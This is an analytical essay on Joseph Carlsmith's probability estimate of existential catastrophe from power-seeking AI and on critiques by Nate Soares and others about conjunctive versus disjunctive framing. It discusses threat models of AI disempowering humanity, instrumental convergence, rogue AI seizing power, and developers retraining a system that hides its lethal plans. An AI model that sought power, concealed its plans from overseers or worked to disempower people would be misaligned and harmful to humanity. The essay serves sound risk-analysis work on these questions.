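Carlsmith explained the change a year later. Dividing 5% by his 65% for premise 1 gives a risk of about 8% if APS systems are built. He had in effect predicted that, on seeing such systems, he would be about 92% sure that things would be fine. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that by machines that outperform humans in science, strategy and persuasion. If he still gave premise 1 a probability of 65%, a total above 10% would mean a risk above 15% if such systems are built.

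This only partly supports the critic's suspicion about the conditional probabilities, because it rests on a forecast of Carlsmith's own fear. He points out that someone with a phobia of flying knows a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane, which is no reason to think it more likely now. He considers it a judgment call whether to trust his future fear, and sides with his future self, who will have seen a lot more evidence.

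Carlsmith notes that if your beliefs are consistent, you can never think it more than 50% likely that your probability for something will later double. His own estimate of the risk more than doubled soon after he published it. He says he may have received enough worrying evidence in between to justify the change, or he may just have been wrong in 2021.

Carlsmith later condensed the argument in *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, which he prepared as a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025).

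In November 2025 Carlsmith announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He gave no deadline or list of premises, and "double-digit" could mean anything from 10% to 99%, so we can't tell whether his estimate had risen again since 2022. But he said he had become more pessimistic after spending much of the year writing up the most promising plan he knew of for building superintelligence safely.

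## Soares's objection to the six premises and Carlsmith's answer

Soares published *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* in November 2021, with Carlsmith's replies inserted between the paragraphs. Soares called the report clear and well reasoned and agreed that the risk by 2070 was at least 5%, but he thought it was far higher. Most of his comments are about AI and how competently people would handle it. Only the last part criticizes the method of multiplying the probabilities of the premises.

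### Soares's numbers for the same premises

Soares filled in his own probabilities for Carlsmith's three-premise version. The last column, calculated from both men's numbers, shows what Carlsmith's total would be if he adopted Soares's figure for that premise alone.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares | Carlsmith's total with this one change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 85% | 6% |
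| 2. Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% | 12% |
| 3. The dangerous ones disempower humanity, on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 22% |
| All three | 5% | 77% | |

Soares and Carlsmith differ least about when advanced AI will arrive. Adopting Soares's view of timing would raise Carlsmith's estimate of the risk by less than two percentage points. Most of the gap between their estimates comes from their disagreement about how hard alignment is and what happens if people get it wrong. Soares did, however, attribute most of humanity's chance of survival to having more time than he expected, and when Carlsmith asked, he said he would give much better odds if AGI came after 2070.

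Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions. Soares said he had in mind his own idea of a dangerous system, roughly one that can think long and deeply enough to design things like lethal nanomachines. An APS system only has to beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power. If Soares was picturing systems more capable than that, it would help explain why he thought they would almost certainly win.

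He then tried the six-premise version, guessing beforehand that it would give a lower total than 77%. His numbers were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%, eight points lower, even though the two versions describe almost the same event. Because Soares was certain there would be strong incentives to build APS systems, premise 2 of the short list and premise 3 of the long one were the same question for him, but he answered 95% the first time and 90% the second. The long list also split the short list's final premise, which he had put at 95%, into two. He gave each of those 95%, and together they multiply to 90%.

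Nothing about the world had changed between Soares's two calculations, so the difference between them is a small example of the bias he was warning about. The bias lowered his estimate by about a tenth. His figures were off-the-cuff and given to the nearest 5%, and the effect could be larger for someone with less extreme views.

### The pull towards 1 in 2^n

Soares argued that people want to look reasonably uncertain about each step, so they give each one a probability near 50%. A chain of n steps then has a probability of about 1 in 2^n, whatever its subject. Six steps give 1 in 64, or 1.6% (Soares rounded it to 1.5%), and three steps give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Soares pointed out that Carlsmith's 5% is very close to the geometric mean of the two, which is 4.4%. He worried that the report's probabilities were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy", his name for the mistake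 that Yudkowsky saw in Silver's forecast about Trump.

If the number of steps determined the result, Carlsmith's total for the long list should have been one-eighth as large as his total for the short one, but the two were nearly the same. Soares could reply that Carlsmith was trying to make them agree, and that someone who reconciles 12.5% with 1.6% will naturally end up in between.

The individual probabilities fit the theory less well. Carlsmith's geometric mean on the short list is 36% per premise, so a pull towards 50% would have raised his total. Splitting the last step didn't lower its probability either, since Carlsmith gave it 20% as a single premise and the three corresponding premises in the long version multiply to 25%. The conditions are not quite the same, but the difference is in the opposite direction from the one in Soares's numbers.

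The format does make very high estimates hard to reach. To get 77%, a forecaster has to average 92% per premise with three premises and 96% with six. Anyone who refuses to go above 90% on a premise can't get past 73% with three or 53% with six. So a person who shares Soares's view of the world but dislikes extreme numbers will considerably understate the risk. But that doesn't describe Carlsmith. Reluctance to give high numbers might turn a 95% into an 80%, but it is unlikely to turn it into the 35% and 20% that he gave, with reasons, to the two premises to which Soares gave 95%.

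A lower estimate may also be more accurate. A commenter with forecasting experience, replying to Carlsmith's 2021 forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, suggested that working in steps helps good forecasters because people tend to overestimate the chance of something dramatic, and attending to each step corrects for this. However, the commenter had used at most four steps, and warned that a list of several not-too-improbable paths can mislead in the other direction.

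Soares also criticized the reversed argument, in which Carlsmith had listed ways for things to go well and got a 95% chance that they would. The argument is disjunctive because any one item on the list is enough to avoid the catastrophe. Giving each item a probability near 50% therefore pushes the overall chance of avoiding it towards 63/64 (98.4%) with six items, or 7/8 (87.5%) with three.

Soares was right that the reversed list doesn't check the argument's structure, because the 95% follows from the original 5% by De Morgan's law. Carlsmith answered that he had meant the list to help with a different problem, which is that some people think it virtuous to be skeptical and give low probabilities to whatever claims they see. He thought it helped to show them the opposite claims as well. Soares had allowed for this and said that his criticism would then apply to the original argument.

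### Catastrophes outside the premises

People often conflate three objections to Carlsmith's method: that catastrophe could happen in ways his premises don't cover, that his conditional probabilities are too low, and that he treated catastrophe, rather than survival, as the outcome that requires many conditions. Any of them, if correct, would mean his 5% estimate is too low, but each needs different evidence to support it.

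Soares said that models like this should make more use of disjunction, and that his true estimate was above 77% partly because of scenarios outside the three premises. When Carlsmith asked which scenarios he meant, Soares mainly mentioned the accidental deployment of dangerous systems that don't look attractive to deploy, plus a general category of strange and surprising violations of Carlsmith's conditions. Carlsmith's report had already given accidental deployment as an example, so Soares added no specific new scenario.

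In the 2021 exchange, Soares put nearly all the risk on Carlsmith's own chain of premises, and much of his criticism of the method relied on those premises being correlated. His position is commonly summarized as pointing to many independent routes to catastrophe, which is close to the opposite of an argument from correlated premises. The EA Forum topic page, for instance, describes his model as a union of several conditions, any of which can cause catastrophe. The page cites a different argument, from a July 2022 post in which Soares listed things that must go right for humanity to survive.

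His numbers leave little room for extra routes anyway. The three premises give a 77% chance of catastrophe, and in another 15% of cases nobody can build APS systems by 2070. If the remaining 8% all ended in catastrophe, the total would be 85%, so extra routes could supply at most about a tenth of it. This calculation leaves out systems that seek power without qualifying as APS.

Carlsmith answered that little of the probability of catastrophe lies outside his premises. He had explained why in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, where Rob Bensinger, who later wrote up some of Soares's replies, had objected that 95% confidence in avoiding disaster seemed far too high. Carlsmith said that his premise about feasibility is fairly weak, and that almost any story of AI taking over involves a trillion dollars of damage, total disempowerment and a catastrophic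 outcome. He thought that only the premises about strong incentives and hard alignment could easily be false in a world where catastrophe happens anyway. He doubted that such worlds made up more than half of the risk, and he invited critics to describe scenarios that would account for two-thirds of it.

This is a good answer, because the last two premises nearly restate the outcome. It is weakest on the premise that safe systems are "much harder" to build. Soares said he expected alignment to be too hard to finish in the time between the first sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one, but not unusually hard by the standards of past engineering problems. A fairly hard problem with too little time to solve it might not meet Carlsmith's wording but could still end in disaster. Soares counted such cases as fulfilling the premise, so some of the difference between 35% and 95% may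 come from his looser reading of it.

Routes to catastrophe outside the six premises can't explain the difference between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%. If they made up half the risk, which is about the most Carlsmith would consider, his total would rise to 10%. Even if every world with APS systems ended in catastrophe, his total would be only 65%, the probability he gives to such systems being feasible.

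### Conditional probabilities that may be too low

Soares's complaint about conditional probabilities is more serious. He thinks the future usually surprises people who try to describe it in stages. If the first one or two stages on someone's list do happen, the thinking behind the list was probably at least partly right, and the remaining stages become much more likely. The stages may also share an underlying cause that makes all of them more likely. In either case, the later probabilities should be so high that splitting the story into more stages would hardly lower the overall probability.

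Carlsmith agreed with much of this but denied that it makes long arguments illegitimate. He thinks arguments have a kind of "true conjunctiveness", and that a good formulation shows how much. His example of a truly conjunctive prediction is that a shark will eat you next New Year's Day while lightning strikes you, shortly after you win the lottery. For a prediction like this, one should estimate the probability of each part separately and multiply them. At the other extreme, a chief executive's detailed plan for a company also has many steps, but they are correlated because the executive chose them and can push for all of them.

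Soares accepted that some arguments are conjunctive by nature and others disjunctive. This distinction needs some care, because the same event can logically be written in either form. Carlsmith must mean something like the number of separate uncertainties that all have to be resolved one way, given what we know now. He thought the case for AI catastrophe contains at least two, since someone has to build the AI and it then has to kill or disempower us. He regarded three as close to the minimum, and thought reasonable people could be uncertain about each of the three for largely separate reasons.

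Carlsmith's answer is a fair defense against the charge of padding, and Soares could hardly object to how many premises there were, since he got 77% from the same three. But the answer doesn't show that Carlsmith allowed for enough correlation between them.

His other proposal was to turn common causes into premises. If Trump's talent as a campaigner is what would get him through every stage, a forecaster should estimate the probability that he has this talent. Carlsmith noted that Trump might also win without it, so the forecaster needs some disjunction too. For a common cause C, the calculation is

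P(catastrophe) = P(C) × P(catastrophe given C) + P(not C) × P(catastrophe given not C)

Carlsmith's proposal is no longer a simple chain, so it is a partial concession to Soares's point. He suggested three candidates for C: a fast or concentrated takeoff (a rapid jump in AI capabilities, or one in few hands), general incompetence in human institutions, and "Eliezer [Yudkowsky] is right about stuff". He said he hoped to try more versions of this kind.

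He doubted that the facts are strongly connected. The difficulty of alignment doesn't seem to depend on when AGI arrives or how well governments respond, so the best common cause he could find was whose judgment to trust. That kind of connection matters just as much to a forecaster. If learning that Yudkowsky was right about one premise should make you trust him more on the next, the conditional probability of the next premise goes up, even if the underlying facts are unrelated.

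Carlsmith sketched a two-step argument along these lines, which first estimates how likely AGI is by 2070 and then how likely Yudkowsky and his colleagues are to be right about the danger if it arrives. He didn't give numbers. If the risk is 77% when Soares's picture of the world is right and zero otherwise, a total risk of 5% requires the chance that his picture is right to be less than 7%. Someone who gave it a one-in-five chance would get a total of at least 15%. People can easily accept six moderate-looking probabilities without noticing how little credence they leave for the pessimists being right. The calculation doesn't show how much credence the pessimists deserve, and Carlsmith also gave some weight to the possibility that thinking about AI as a rational agent is confused, which would cause several premises to fail together.

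Carlsmith came close to agreeing that one of his numbers was too low, the 40% probability of total disempowerment given a trillion dollars of damage. Soares argued that few systems could do that much damage but not kill everyone, because a small improvement in the quality of thought can make a big difference to what a system can do. Carlsmith was sympathetic and had been considering a higher probability. Raising it to 70%, for example, would take the six-premise total from 5% to 9%. His later reason for revising the 5% upwards also supports this complaint better than it supports Soares's other two.

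### Which side gets the conjunctions

Soares's remaining complaint would apply even if a forecaster had been careful about each premise. When catastrophe needs six things to happen, every doubt about any of them counts in favor of survival. If survival is what needs several things to happen, every doubt counts in favor of catastrophe. To show how that feels, Soares gave an example with three survival conditions. For humanity to reach 2070 alive,

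- we need at least 20 years to prepare (50%),
- the technical problem of alignment has to be pretty easy (75%), and
- the research culture has to take alignment seriously and handle it competently (60%).

The product is 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 22.5%, which leaves a 77.5% risk of catastrophe. Soares said these were not his numbers, so the result's closeness to his 77% is a coincidence. He wanted Carlsmith to reconcile a conjunctive account of catastrophe with a conjunctive account of survival, and reversing the original list can't do that.

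The failure of a survival condition can lead to catastrophe through steps that Carlsmith's premises already cover. A careless research culture, for example, would do harm by making people more likely to deploy dangerous systems and then fail to correct them. Somebody persuaded by Soares's list could therefore raise the probabilities of those premises instead of adding new routes to catastrophe.

Carlsmith found the example helpful but replied that the answer depends mostly on whether humanity needs all three conditions. He said humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. He also wasn't sure what it would mean to give a probability to "we need all three", since he already thought there was some chance of surviving without meeting all of them.

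Carlsmith could have put this more strongly. If nobody can build APS systems before 2070, the catastrophe he was writing about won't happen, even if alignment is still unsolved by then. He gave a 35% chance that nobody can, so on his view the chance of avoiding that catastrophe is at least 35%, which is more than the 22.5% in the example. The three conditions are plausible only as requirements for surviving in a world where such systems exist.

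Soares's own warning about correlation applies to the example too. If humanity gets 20 years to prepare, researchers have longer to learn about alignment, and a competent culture is more likely to develop. Raising the last two probabilities to 85% and 80% would increase the chance of survival from 22.5% to 34%.

The example still raises a difficulty for Carlsmith. Suppose that APS systems exist, that the three conditions have the probabilities Soares used, and that humanity is certain to survive if all of them hold. Carlsmith's original numbers then imply a 92% chance of survival. This requires about a 90% chance of survival when at least one condition is missing, because 0.225 × 100% + 0.775 × 90% ≈ 92%. Under his revised risk estimate of more than 10%, with the probability that APS systems are feasible kept at 65%, the chance of survival when a condition is missing is still about 80%. Many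 people who would accept each of his premises individually might hesitate to say that humanity would probably survive if AI came quickly, alignment were hard or researchers were careless.

That belief isn't absurd, however. Carlsmith expected researchers to spend years working with increasingly capable systems and learning from mistakes, while companies limited what each system could do. If he was right, missing one of the three conditions would often be survivable. The reply to Soares therefore depends on facts about AI development, and changing the form of the argument only makes those facts easier to identify.

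### How much of the gap is structural

Carlsmith and Soares both used the three-premise chain, so the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% doesn't come from a difference in arithmetic. The structure of the argument could contribute to the gap only by leaving out routes to catastrophe or by influencing the probabilities they chose. Carlsmith allows at most two percentage points for omitted routes. His later revision suggests that doubling the estimate might be about right to correct the probabilities, although he may have revised it partly because of new evidence. Together these corrections raise 5% to about 12%. On this rough accounting, structure explains about 7 of the 72 points, and the other 65 come from disagreement about the world. Someone who thinks the list of premises led Carlsmith to treat survival as the default would attribute more of the gap to structure, but would have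 to show which of his probabilities it distorted and by how much.

In a later comment on the forum post *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, Yudkowsky again accused Carlsmith of committing the multiple-stage fallacy in his 5% estimate, and mocked him for giving only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Another commenter replied that the 80% was for a different premise, that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems, which are a narrower category than agentic AI. This commenter put the premise at about 90% but agreed that Carlsmith had committed the fallacy. Someone else found it hard to imagine any definition of strong incentives that companies' behavior didn't already meet. Raising the premise to 100% and leaving the other five unchanged would increase the total only from 5.1% to 6.4%.

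The larger disagreements are about how people would behave. Soares expected the period around the first dangerous systems to be chaotic. In one of his examples, developers catch an AI drawing up plans to kill everyone and simply retrain it until the plans stop appearing. In another, a company releases an unsafe system because a government already has a copy and will use it even more recklessly. Carlsmith thought the second example was quite imaginable, but he expected a much bigger reaction if the head of an AI company saw plans like those in the first. He also thought alignment might turn out to be fairly easy, if systems mostly do what people train them to do.

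Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about whether governments would respond to warnings. Soares pointed to the coronavirus, which he called a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments still wouldn't stop experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling but noted that much smaller nuclear accidents had provoked a strong reaction. He imagined an AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it, and thought the result might be research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centers. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change minds but didn't think it would happen, because an AI capable of killing 50 million people would probably be capable of killing everyone.

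Carlsmith attributed the gap to putting more weight than Soares on fairly hopeful answers to many questions, including how easy alignment is, how fast AI improves and how competently people respond. He therefore gave a substantial chance of failure to several premises that Soares considered more than 90% likely, and he said that "this adds up" across the premises.

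## Soares's list of what must go right for humanity to survive

In July 2022 Soares put the chance that misaligned AI ruins humanity's future within our lifetimes at more than 90%. People kept telling him they couldn't see why he was so confident, because they thought he was predicting a disaster that required many steps to go a particular way. He replied in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that most possible futures end in ruin and that survival requires many things to go right.

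Eight months earlier, Soares had assigned higher probabilities to Carlsmith's premises than Carlsmith did. This time, he listed what must go right for humanity to survive instead of using those premises. He left out disasters caused by people misusing AI, which he thought would be much easier to handle if everything on the list went right.

### The conditions

One group of conditions concerns the state of the world. There must be a way to use an early AGI that people can align to keep the world from being destroyed, and a leading organization must know about this strategy and accept it. That organization needs enough time to build, align and deploy the system. Soares thinks this very likely requires either that nobody else can build AGI for several years or that everyone who can is cautious and friendly. Governments must also avoid blundering in ways that stop the project.

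For technical alignment to succeed, researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. They need a lot of time, unless many people's work on the problems can add up quickly. They also have to do much of the work before there is an AGI to study, or the world has to hold off deploying a misaligned one until they finish.

The remaining conditions are about the organizations that build AI. The teams that reach AGI first must care about alignment in the right way, which for Soares rules out people who think they only need to raise the AI with kindness. Their managers must tell real solutions from fake ones, probably under great pressure and while experts disagree. The teams also must not leak their technology or split up in a way that spreads it to rivals.

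Soares lists about fifteen conditions. He doesn't give a probability for any of them, so unlike Carlsmith's 5%, his 90% isn't a product of separate probabilities. But a list this long could lead to such a number. If all fifteen conditions were necessary and independent, someone who gave each an 86% chance of being met would have to give only a 10% chance to all of them being met.

The fifteen items overlap, though. Time comes up in all three groups, as a lead over rivals, as time for research, and as a reason not to leak insights that would shrink the lead. Someone who estimated every item separately would count a shortage of time more than once.

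Nearly all the conditions also apply to a single way of surviving, in which an organization builds an aligned AGI and uses it to make the world safe. Soares mentions one alternative, that people might learn to run copies of human brains on computers before anyone builds AGI, but he is too pessimistic about such plans to lower his estimate of the risk below 90%. He doesn't discuss a lasting ban on AGI. Yet *The Problem*, a later statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes extinction as the default outcome unless governments halt development. If a ban has a real chance of working, the chance of survival is higher than the chance of meeting every condition on the 2022 list.

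### Competence as a common cause

Soares expected people to accuse him of making Carlsmith's mistake in reverse, by multiplying fairly low probabilities for conditions that tend to hold or fail together. He agreed that the conditions are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent humanity is. A civilization that can solve one of these problems can probably solve others, so survival is more likely than the product of the separate probabilities.

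A small model shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that humanity turns out to be highly competent, in which case it meets each of three survival conditions with probability 90%. Otherwise it meets each with probability 20%. If the conditions are independent once we know how competent humanity is, the chance of meeting all three is

0.20 × 0.90³ + 0.80 × 0.20³ = 0.146 + 0.006 ≈ 15%.

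Averaged over the two cases, each condition has a probability of 34%. A forecaster who used these averages and treated the conditions as independent would put the probability of all three at 0.34³, or 4%. As with Trump's stages, the correct conditional probabilities rise, from 34% for the first condition to 57% for the second and 78% for the third.

Nearly all of the 15% chance of survival comes from the case where humanity is competent. Soares's own remaining hope is similar: he might be wrong about humanity's competence or about his whole model, and he sees only a tiny chance of survival otherwise. He adds that listing more problems can never push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about competence. Strictly, that holds only if a competent humanity would solve every problem on the list. With ten conditions instead of three, survival in the model falls to 7%, because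 even the competent civilization meets all ten only about a third of the time.

Still, once the model includes competence, the length of the list matters far less than it first seemed to, and most of the disagreement is about the probability of high competence. With three conditions and the success rates above, the risk exceeds 90% only if that probability is below about 13%.

Soares supports his low opinion of humanity's competence with the US government's response to COVID, when officials banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. He also notes that only a tiny fraction of the AI field works on alignment. He doubts that a smaller AI disaster would make people take the risk seriously, because a shock usually leaves the world in a stranger state rather than the one you wanted. In a later discussion of an essay by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, a critic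 replied that the Department of Defense would probably handle AGI for the government. The critic considered the department much more competent, and capable of moves like blocking exports of chip-making equipment to China.

These few examples all come from one country, and they probably aren't enough to establish whether the chance of high competence is 10% or 30%. In the model, the chance of survival is 8% in the first case and 22% in the second.

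Rob Bensinger, who helped edit Soares's post, repeated its argument in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) but didn't think it was decisive by itself. He noted that NASA usually launches rockets successfully, even though a launch needs many things to go right at once. He thought the disjunctive framing helps show how someone could rationally reach a very high estimate of the risk, but only if enough evidence supports it.

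### Conditions that can replace each other

Soares also conceded that some conditions trade off against each other. A good enough technical solution might mean that the teams don't have to be well run or that countries don't have to coordinate. If so, failing one condition isn't always fatal, and multiplying the probabilities of all the conditions gives too low a chance of survival, even if the forecaster handles the correlations correctly.

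Alex Lintz built a model around this idea in *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe* (2022), loosely inspired by a conversation with Soares. The pillars are technical alignment, safety-conscious decisions about deployment, and coordination between the organizations that could deploy AGI. In the model, humanity needs 100 points. It could get them by doing fairly well on all three (33, 33 and 34) or extremely well on one (90, 5 and 5), though it generally needs at least a little progress on each.

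Success on one pillar can also make another easier. In Lintz's example, a foolproof way of reading an AI's mind is worth 60 technical points. It could then add another 60 points for deployment decisions with little extra effort, because it would be obvious whether a system was safe.

If any two of the three conditions in the competence model were enough, the probability of survival would rise from 15% to 28%. That is still low, and Lintz thinks we may well fail. But how far the conditions can substitute for each other matters about as much as how many there are.

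### Whether a rogue AI would win

Lintz says that the model assumes deploying unaligned AGI would almost certainly kill everyone. Soares doesn't list this among his assumptions. A commenter called titotal, a computational physicist, objected that Soares had assumed, without saying so, that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity. titotal added that an AI might do things we don't want without causing human extinction.

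The unstated premise affects the whole estimate. Suppose there is a 90% chance that humanity fails at least one condition and faces a rogue AI, but the AI wins only half the time. The risk of ruin from that encounter is then 45%, no matter how many conditions are on the list.

Bensinger replied about a week later that human intelligence is a low bar. Evolution never selected our brains for science, and most people can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads. In the board game Go, only a year passed between an AI's first win against a human professional and a professional's last win against the best AI. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed what humans had learned in 2,500 years of study after playing against itself for about 72 hours. Bensinger called this a strong hint about science, not a proof. In 2023 he added a disjunctive argument that an AI might outdo human scientists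 through speed, mathematical ability or the capacity to run on more hardware, any one of which he thinks would be enough.

All of this supports the claim that AI will think better than people, but Bensinger needs to show more than that. Players start a game of Go with equal resources, whereas a rogue AI would start with very few and humans with nearly all of them. titotal later argued that any plan for world domination would probably require a long series of physical experiments, which people might detect. An AI that expected a more powerful rival to appear soon might also rebel too early. Its defeat would prompt more monitoring and research, making the next attempt less likely to succeed. Soares would presumably answer that people won't learn much from the warning, so the disagreement would again be about how competent people are.

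Some of Lintz's readers suggested a less extreme assumption, that humanity might keep the first generation or two of AGI under control, for example by restricting its uses. One reader cited the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks weaker AI systems could delay the point at which an unsolved alignment problem becomes fatal, though not forever. On that view, Soares's conditions still have to hold eventually, but people could have more time to meet them and would get some practice first.

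A misaligned AI also has to try to take power before it can defeat anyone, and the list relies on instrumental convergence for this step. In a thought experiment, Bensinger imagines picking a plan at random from all the plans that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal. He thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because such plans work better if they include collecting resources and removing threats.

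This is strong convergence, applied to plans as well as to the agents that make them. The argument also assumes that current methods lead to AI systems that behave more like randomly chosen plans than like a civilization of brilliant humans. titotal disputes this, arguing that developers train systems towards a target rather than picking them at random, and that a system that only has to do a reasonably good job doesn't need to conquer the world. If misaligned systems had only a slight tendency to seek power, failing one of Soares's conditions would be much less likely to be fatal, at least where any single system is concerned.

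### A state in which catastrophe stays unlikely

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, had a related criticism. Carlsmith asked how likely a catastrophe is, and Lifland thinks we should also ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Such a state might combine an agreement among the major developers to slow down, safe AI systems that monitor for dangerous ones, and a great deal of alignment research.

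Soares worries that Carlsmith's wording leads people to imagine one system, or one set of systems, and forget about everyone else who might build another. Suppose a single developer has a 10% chance of deploying an AI that disempowers humanity. If ten developers each have that chance independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 65%. If either all of them do so or none does, the chance stays at 10%. A reader who pictured only one developer would think 65% was far too high.

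Carlsmith replied that aiming for a good final state would make the question too broad by bringing in misuse of aligned AI, mediocre futures and risks unrelated to AI. But he agreed that humanity needs to reach a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower it, and that his report could have stressed this more. Lifland accepted that the other risks were out of scope, but answered that forecasters still need to know which states would be stable.

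One can accept Lifland's point and still use Carlsmith's chain of premises, as Lifland did himself. He gave the six premises probabilities of 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. The point can be taken too far, though, because the chance of missing Lifland's goal is higher than the risk Carlsmith was estimating. A world could fail to reach lasting safety by 2070 without having had a catastrophe by then.

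Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, proposed applying the same idea to skeptics' arguments, using Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which lists gaps in the usual argument for existential risk from AI and describes how the world might look if each gap mattered. Grace thought the risk was a reasonable concern but didn't see how anyone could consider it overwhelmingly likely. Dai suggested asking whether humanity would be permanently safe in each of those worlds and, if not, what the main obstacles would be.

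For instance, the argument Grace outlines begins with the claim that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals. Even if the first such systems are harmless tools instead, that would not be enough to keep humanity safe. Grace notes that goal-directed systems are likely to be economically valuable, so somebody might build one later.

Dai thought the collected obstacles might resemble *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, a list that Dai started in 2019 and Daniel Kokotajlo later helped maintain. Seeing them all together might make a reader think catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely, and Dai put the probability at 80%. Lifland broadly agreed with the exercise.

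The list does correct the mistaken assumption that a world without an immediate disaster will stay safe. But the 80% doesn't follow from the list. Dai says that the items aren't fully disjunctive, because some are causes or special cases of others. For example, one item, poor global coordination, leads to another, too little time for safety work. Other items, such as a small group using AI to impose its values on everyone, needn't involve AI systems seeking power. Another commenter doubts that one can estimate risk from a long list of obstacles, because a few underlying facts, such as how quickly AI takes off and whether alignment is harder than building capable AI, probably determine most of them.

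### What the separate routes are

Sempere leaned towards seeing AI catastrophe as conjunctive and felt pressure from people around him to accept that Soares had refuted Carlsmith's method. The critic who had brought up the Department of Defense complained that Soares states many beliefs in his post but gives few mechanisms or opposing considerations. That leaves readers to judge each condition by whether it sounds plausible.

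Bensinger, who took part in the discussion, considered Soares's arguments good but thought it too strong to say they had "debunked" the conjunctive view. He agreed that one has to look at the world to find out how conjunctive the risk is, and said this was why Soares had given arguments. Under the original post, another reader had complained that Soares ignored slower progress, later arrival of AGI and the possibility that warnings would lead to a huge effort to prevent disaster. Bensinger answered that the post was mainly for people who already knew MIRI was pessimistic and couldn't understand why Soares called the risk disjunctive. This is a fair defense of what Soares called a toy model, but a post with that purpose can't do much to justify a number above 90%.

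Greg Colbourn made a bolder version of the argument in a 2023 essay. He listed four unsolved parts of the alignment problem: giving an AI the right objective, making sure it adopts that objective, preventing misuse, and coordinating between many actors. An approach that helps with one or two leaves the others unsolved, so he concluded that disaster is the default once AGI exists. He offered $1,000 for a satisfying, detailed technical argument that the risk given AGI is 10% or less.

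One reader wondered what the disjuncts (the separate routes to disaster) were supposed to be. The reader said that to count each of Colbourn's four problems as a route, one has to show that failing at it would probably be disastrous even if humanity succeeded at the other three. The reader applied the same test to the example Soares had given Carlsmith, in which three conditions leave a 22.5% chance of survival. If having less than 20 years to prepare is a route by itself, then humanity must be likely to die out even when alignment is pretty easy and the researchers are competent. The reader didn't find that obvious and thought that supporting it would take several further assumptions, which would make the case for the disjunctive framing conjunctive.

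Colbourn replied that we might have two years instead of 20, that nobody claimed to have solved any of his four problems, and that a critic has to rebut all the routes because any one is enough. But a problem that nobody has solved may still get solved in time, and a critic only has to rebut routes that somebody has made a case for. The reader's demand was also a little too strict. Colbourn could argue for a high risk from one well-supported route, so he needn't defend all four unless he wants to say that each is fatal. Colbourn also said he was fairly optimistic that people could stop building AGI, and that his argument was about the risk if they don't.

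This exchange reflects a disagreement about what to expect when nobody knows much. The reader pointed out that there are no detailed technical arguments for a risk above 10% either. In a conversation that Bensinger quotes, Yudkowsky argued that uncertainty is no reason for hope. He said that hitting a small target, such as landing a rocket on the moon, requires knowing where you are steering, so the less we understand, the worse our chances are. Aryeh Englander replied that this applies to uncertainty within Yudkowsky's picture of the problem, but that other people have different pictures, some of which don't resemble aiming a rocket, and giving those some weight should lower the risk estimate. Yudkowsky answered that hard problems always attract optimists who don't see the difficulty, and that no number of them could make a badly designed flying machine fly.

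He is right that their opinions wouldn't change the machine, but somebody deciding whether to bet on it still has to ask how often people as confident as Yudkowsky turn out to be wrong. Suppose the risk is 95% if Yudkowsky and Soares's picture is right and averages 10% if it is wrong. To put the overall risk at 90%, one has to be about 94% sure that their picture is right.

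## What reviewers' and superforecasters' numbers show about chained estimates

Soares worked through both of Carlsmith's lists of premises, and his total was eight points lower with the longer one. This is evidence from one person that splitting a story into more premises lowers the estimate. More than thirty other people put probabilities on the six premises between 2021 and 2023, so we can look for the same effect in their answers. Their numbers are useful here as evidence about how people estimate, not as forecasts of the risk today.

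### The reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of Carlsmith's draft, and *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2021) contains twelve of them, along with the reviewers' probabilities. Besides Soares, Lifland, Tarsney and Thorstad, the reviewers were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ben Levinstein, Neel Nanda, David Wallace and two anonymous reviewers (a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist).

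Their totals run from Thorstad's 0.00002% to Soares's figure of more than 77%, which is over three million times higher. Seven of the twelve were below Carlsmith's 5% and five were above it. Here are three of them in full, with the product of each person's answers added:

| By 2070 | Thorstad | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 75% | 30% | 77% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 20% | 80% | 90% |
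| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 0.1% | 15% | 75% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 0.5% | 30% | 95% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 98% | 75% | 98% |
| Product | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Total the reviewer gave | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 65% |

Multiplying estimates for six premises doesn't give everyone the same small number. Two reviewers did end up near the 1.6% that answering 50% to every premise would give, but neither answered that way. Wallace gave 10% to premise 1 and 95% to premise 4, while the anonymous engineer gave 90% to premise 1 and 10% to premise 4.

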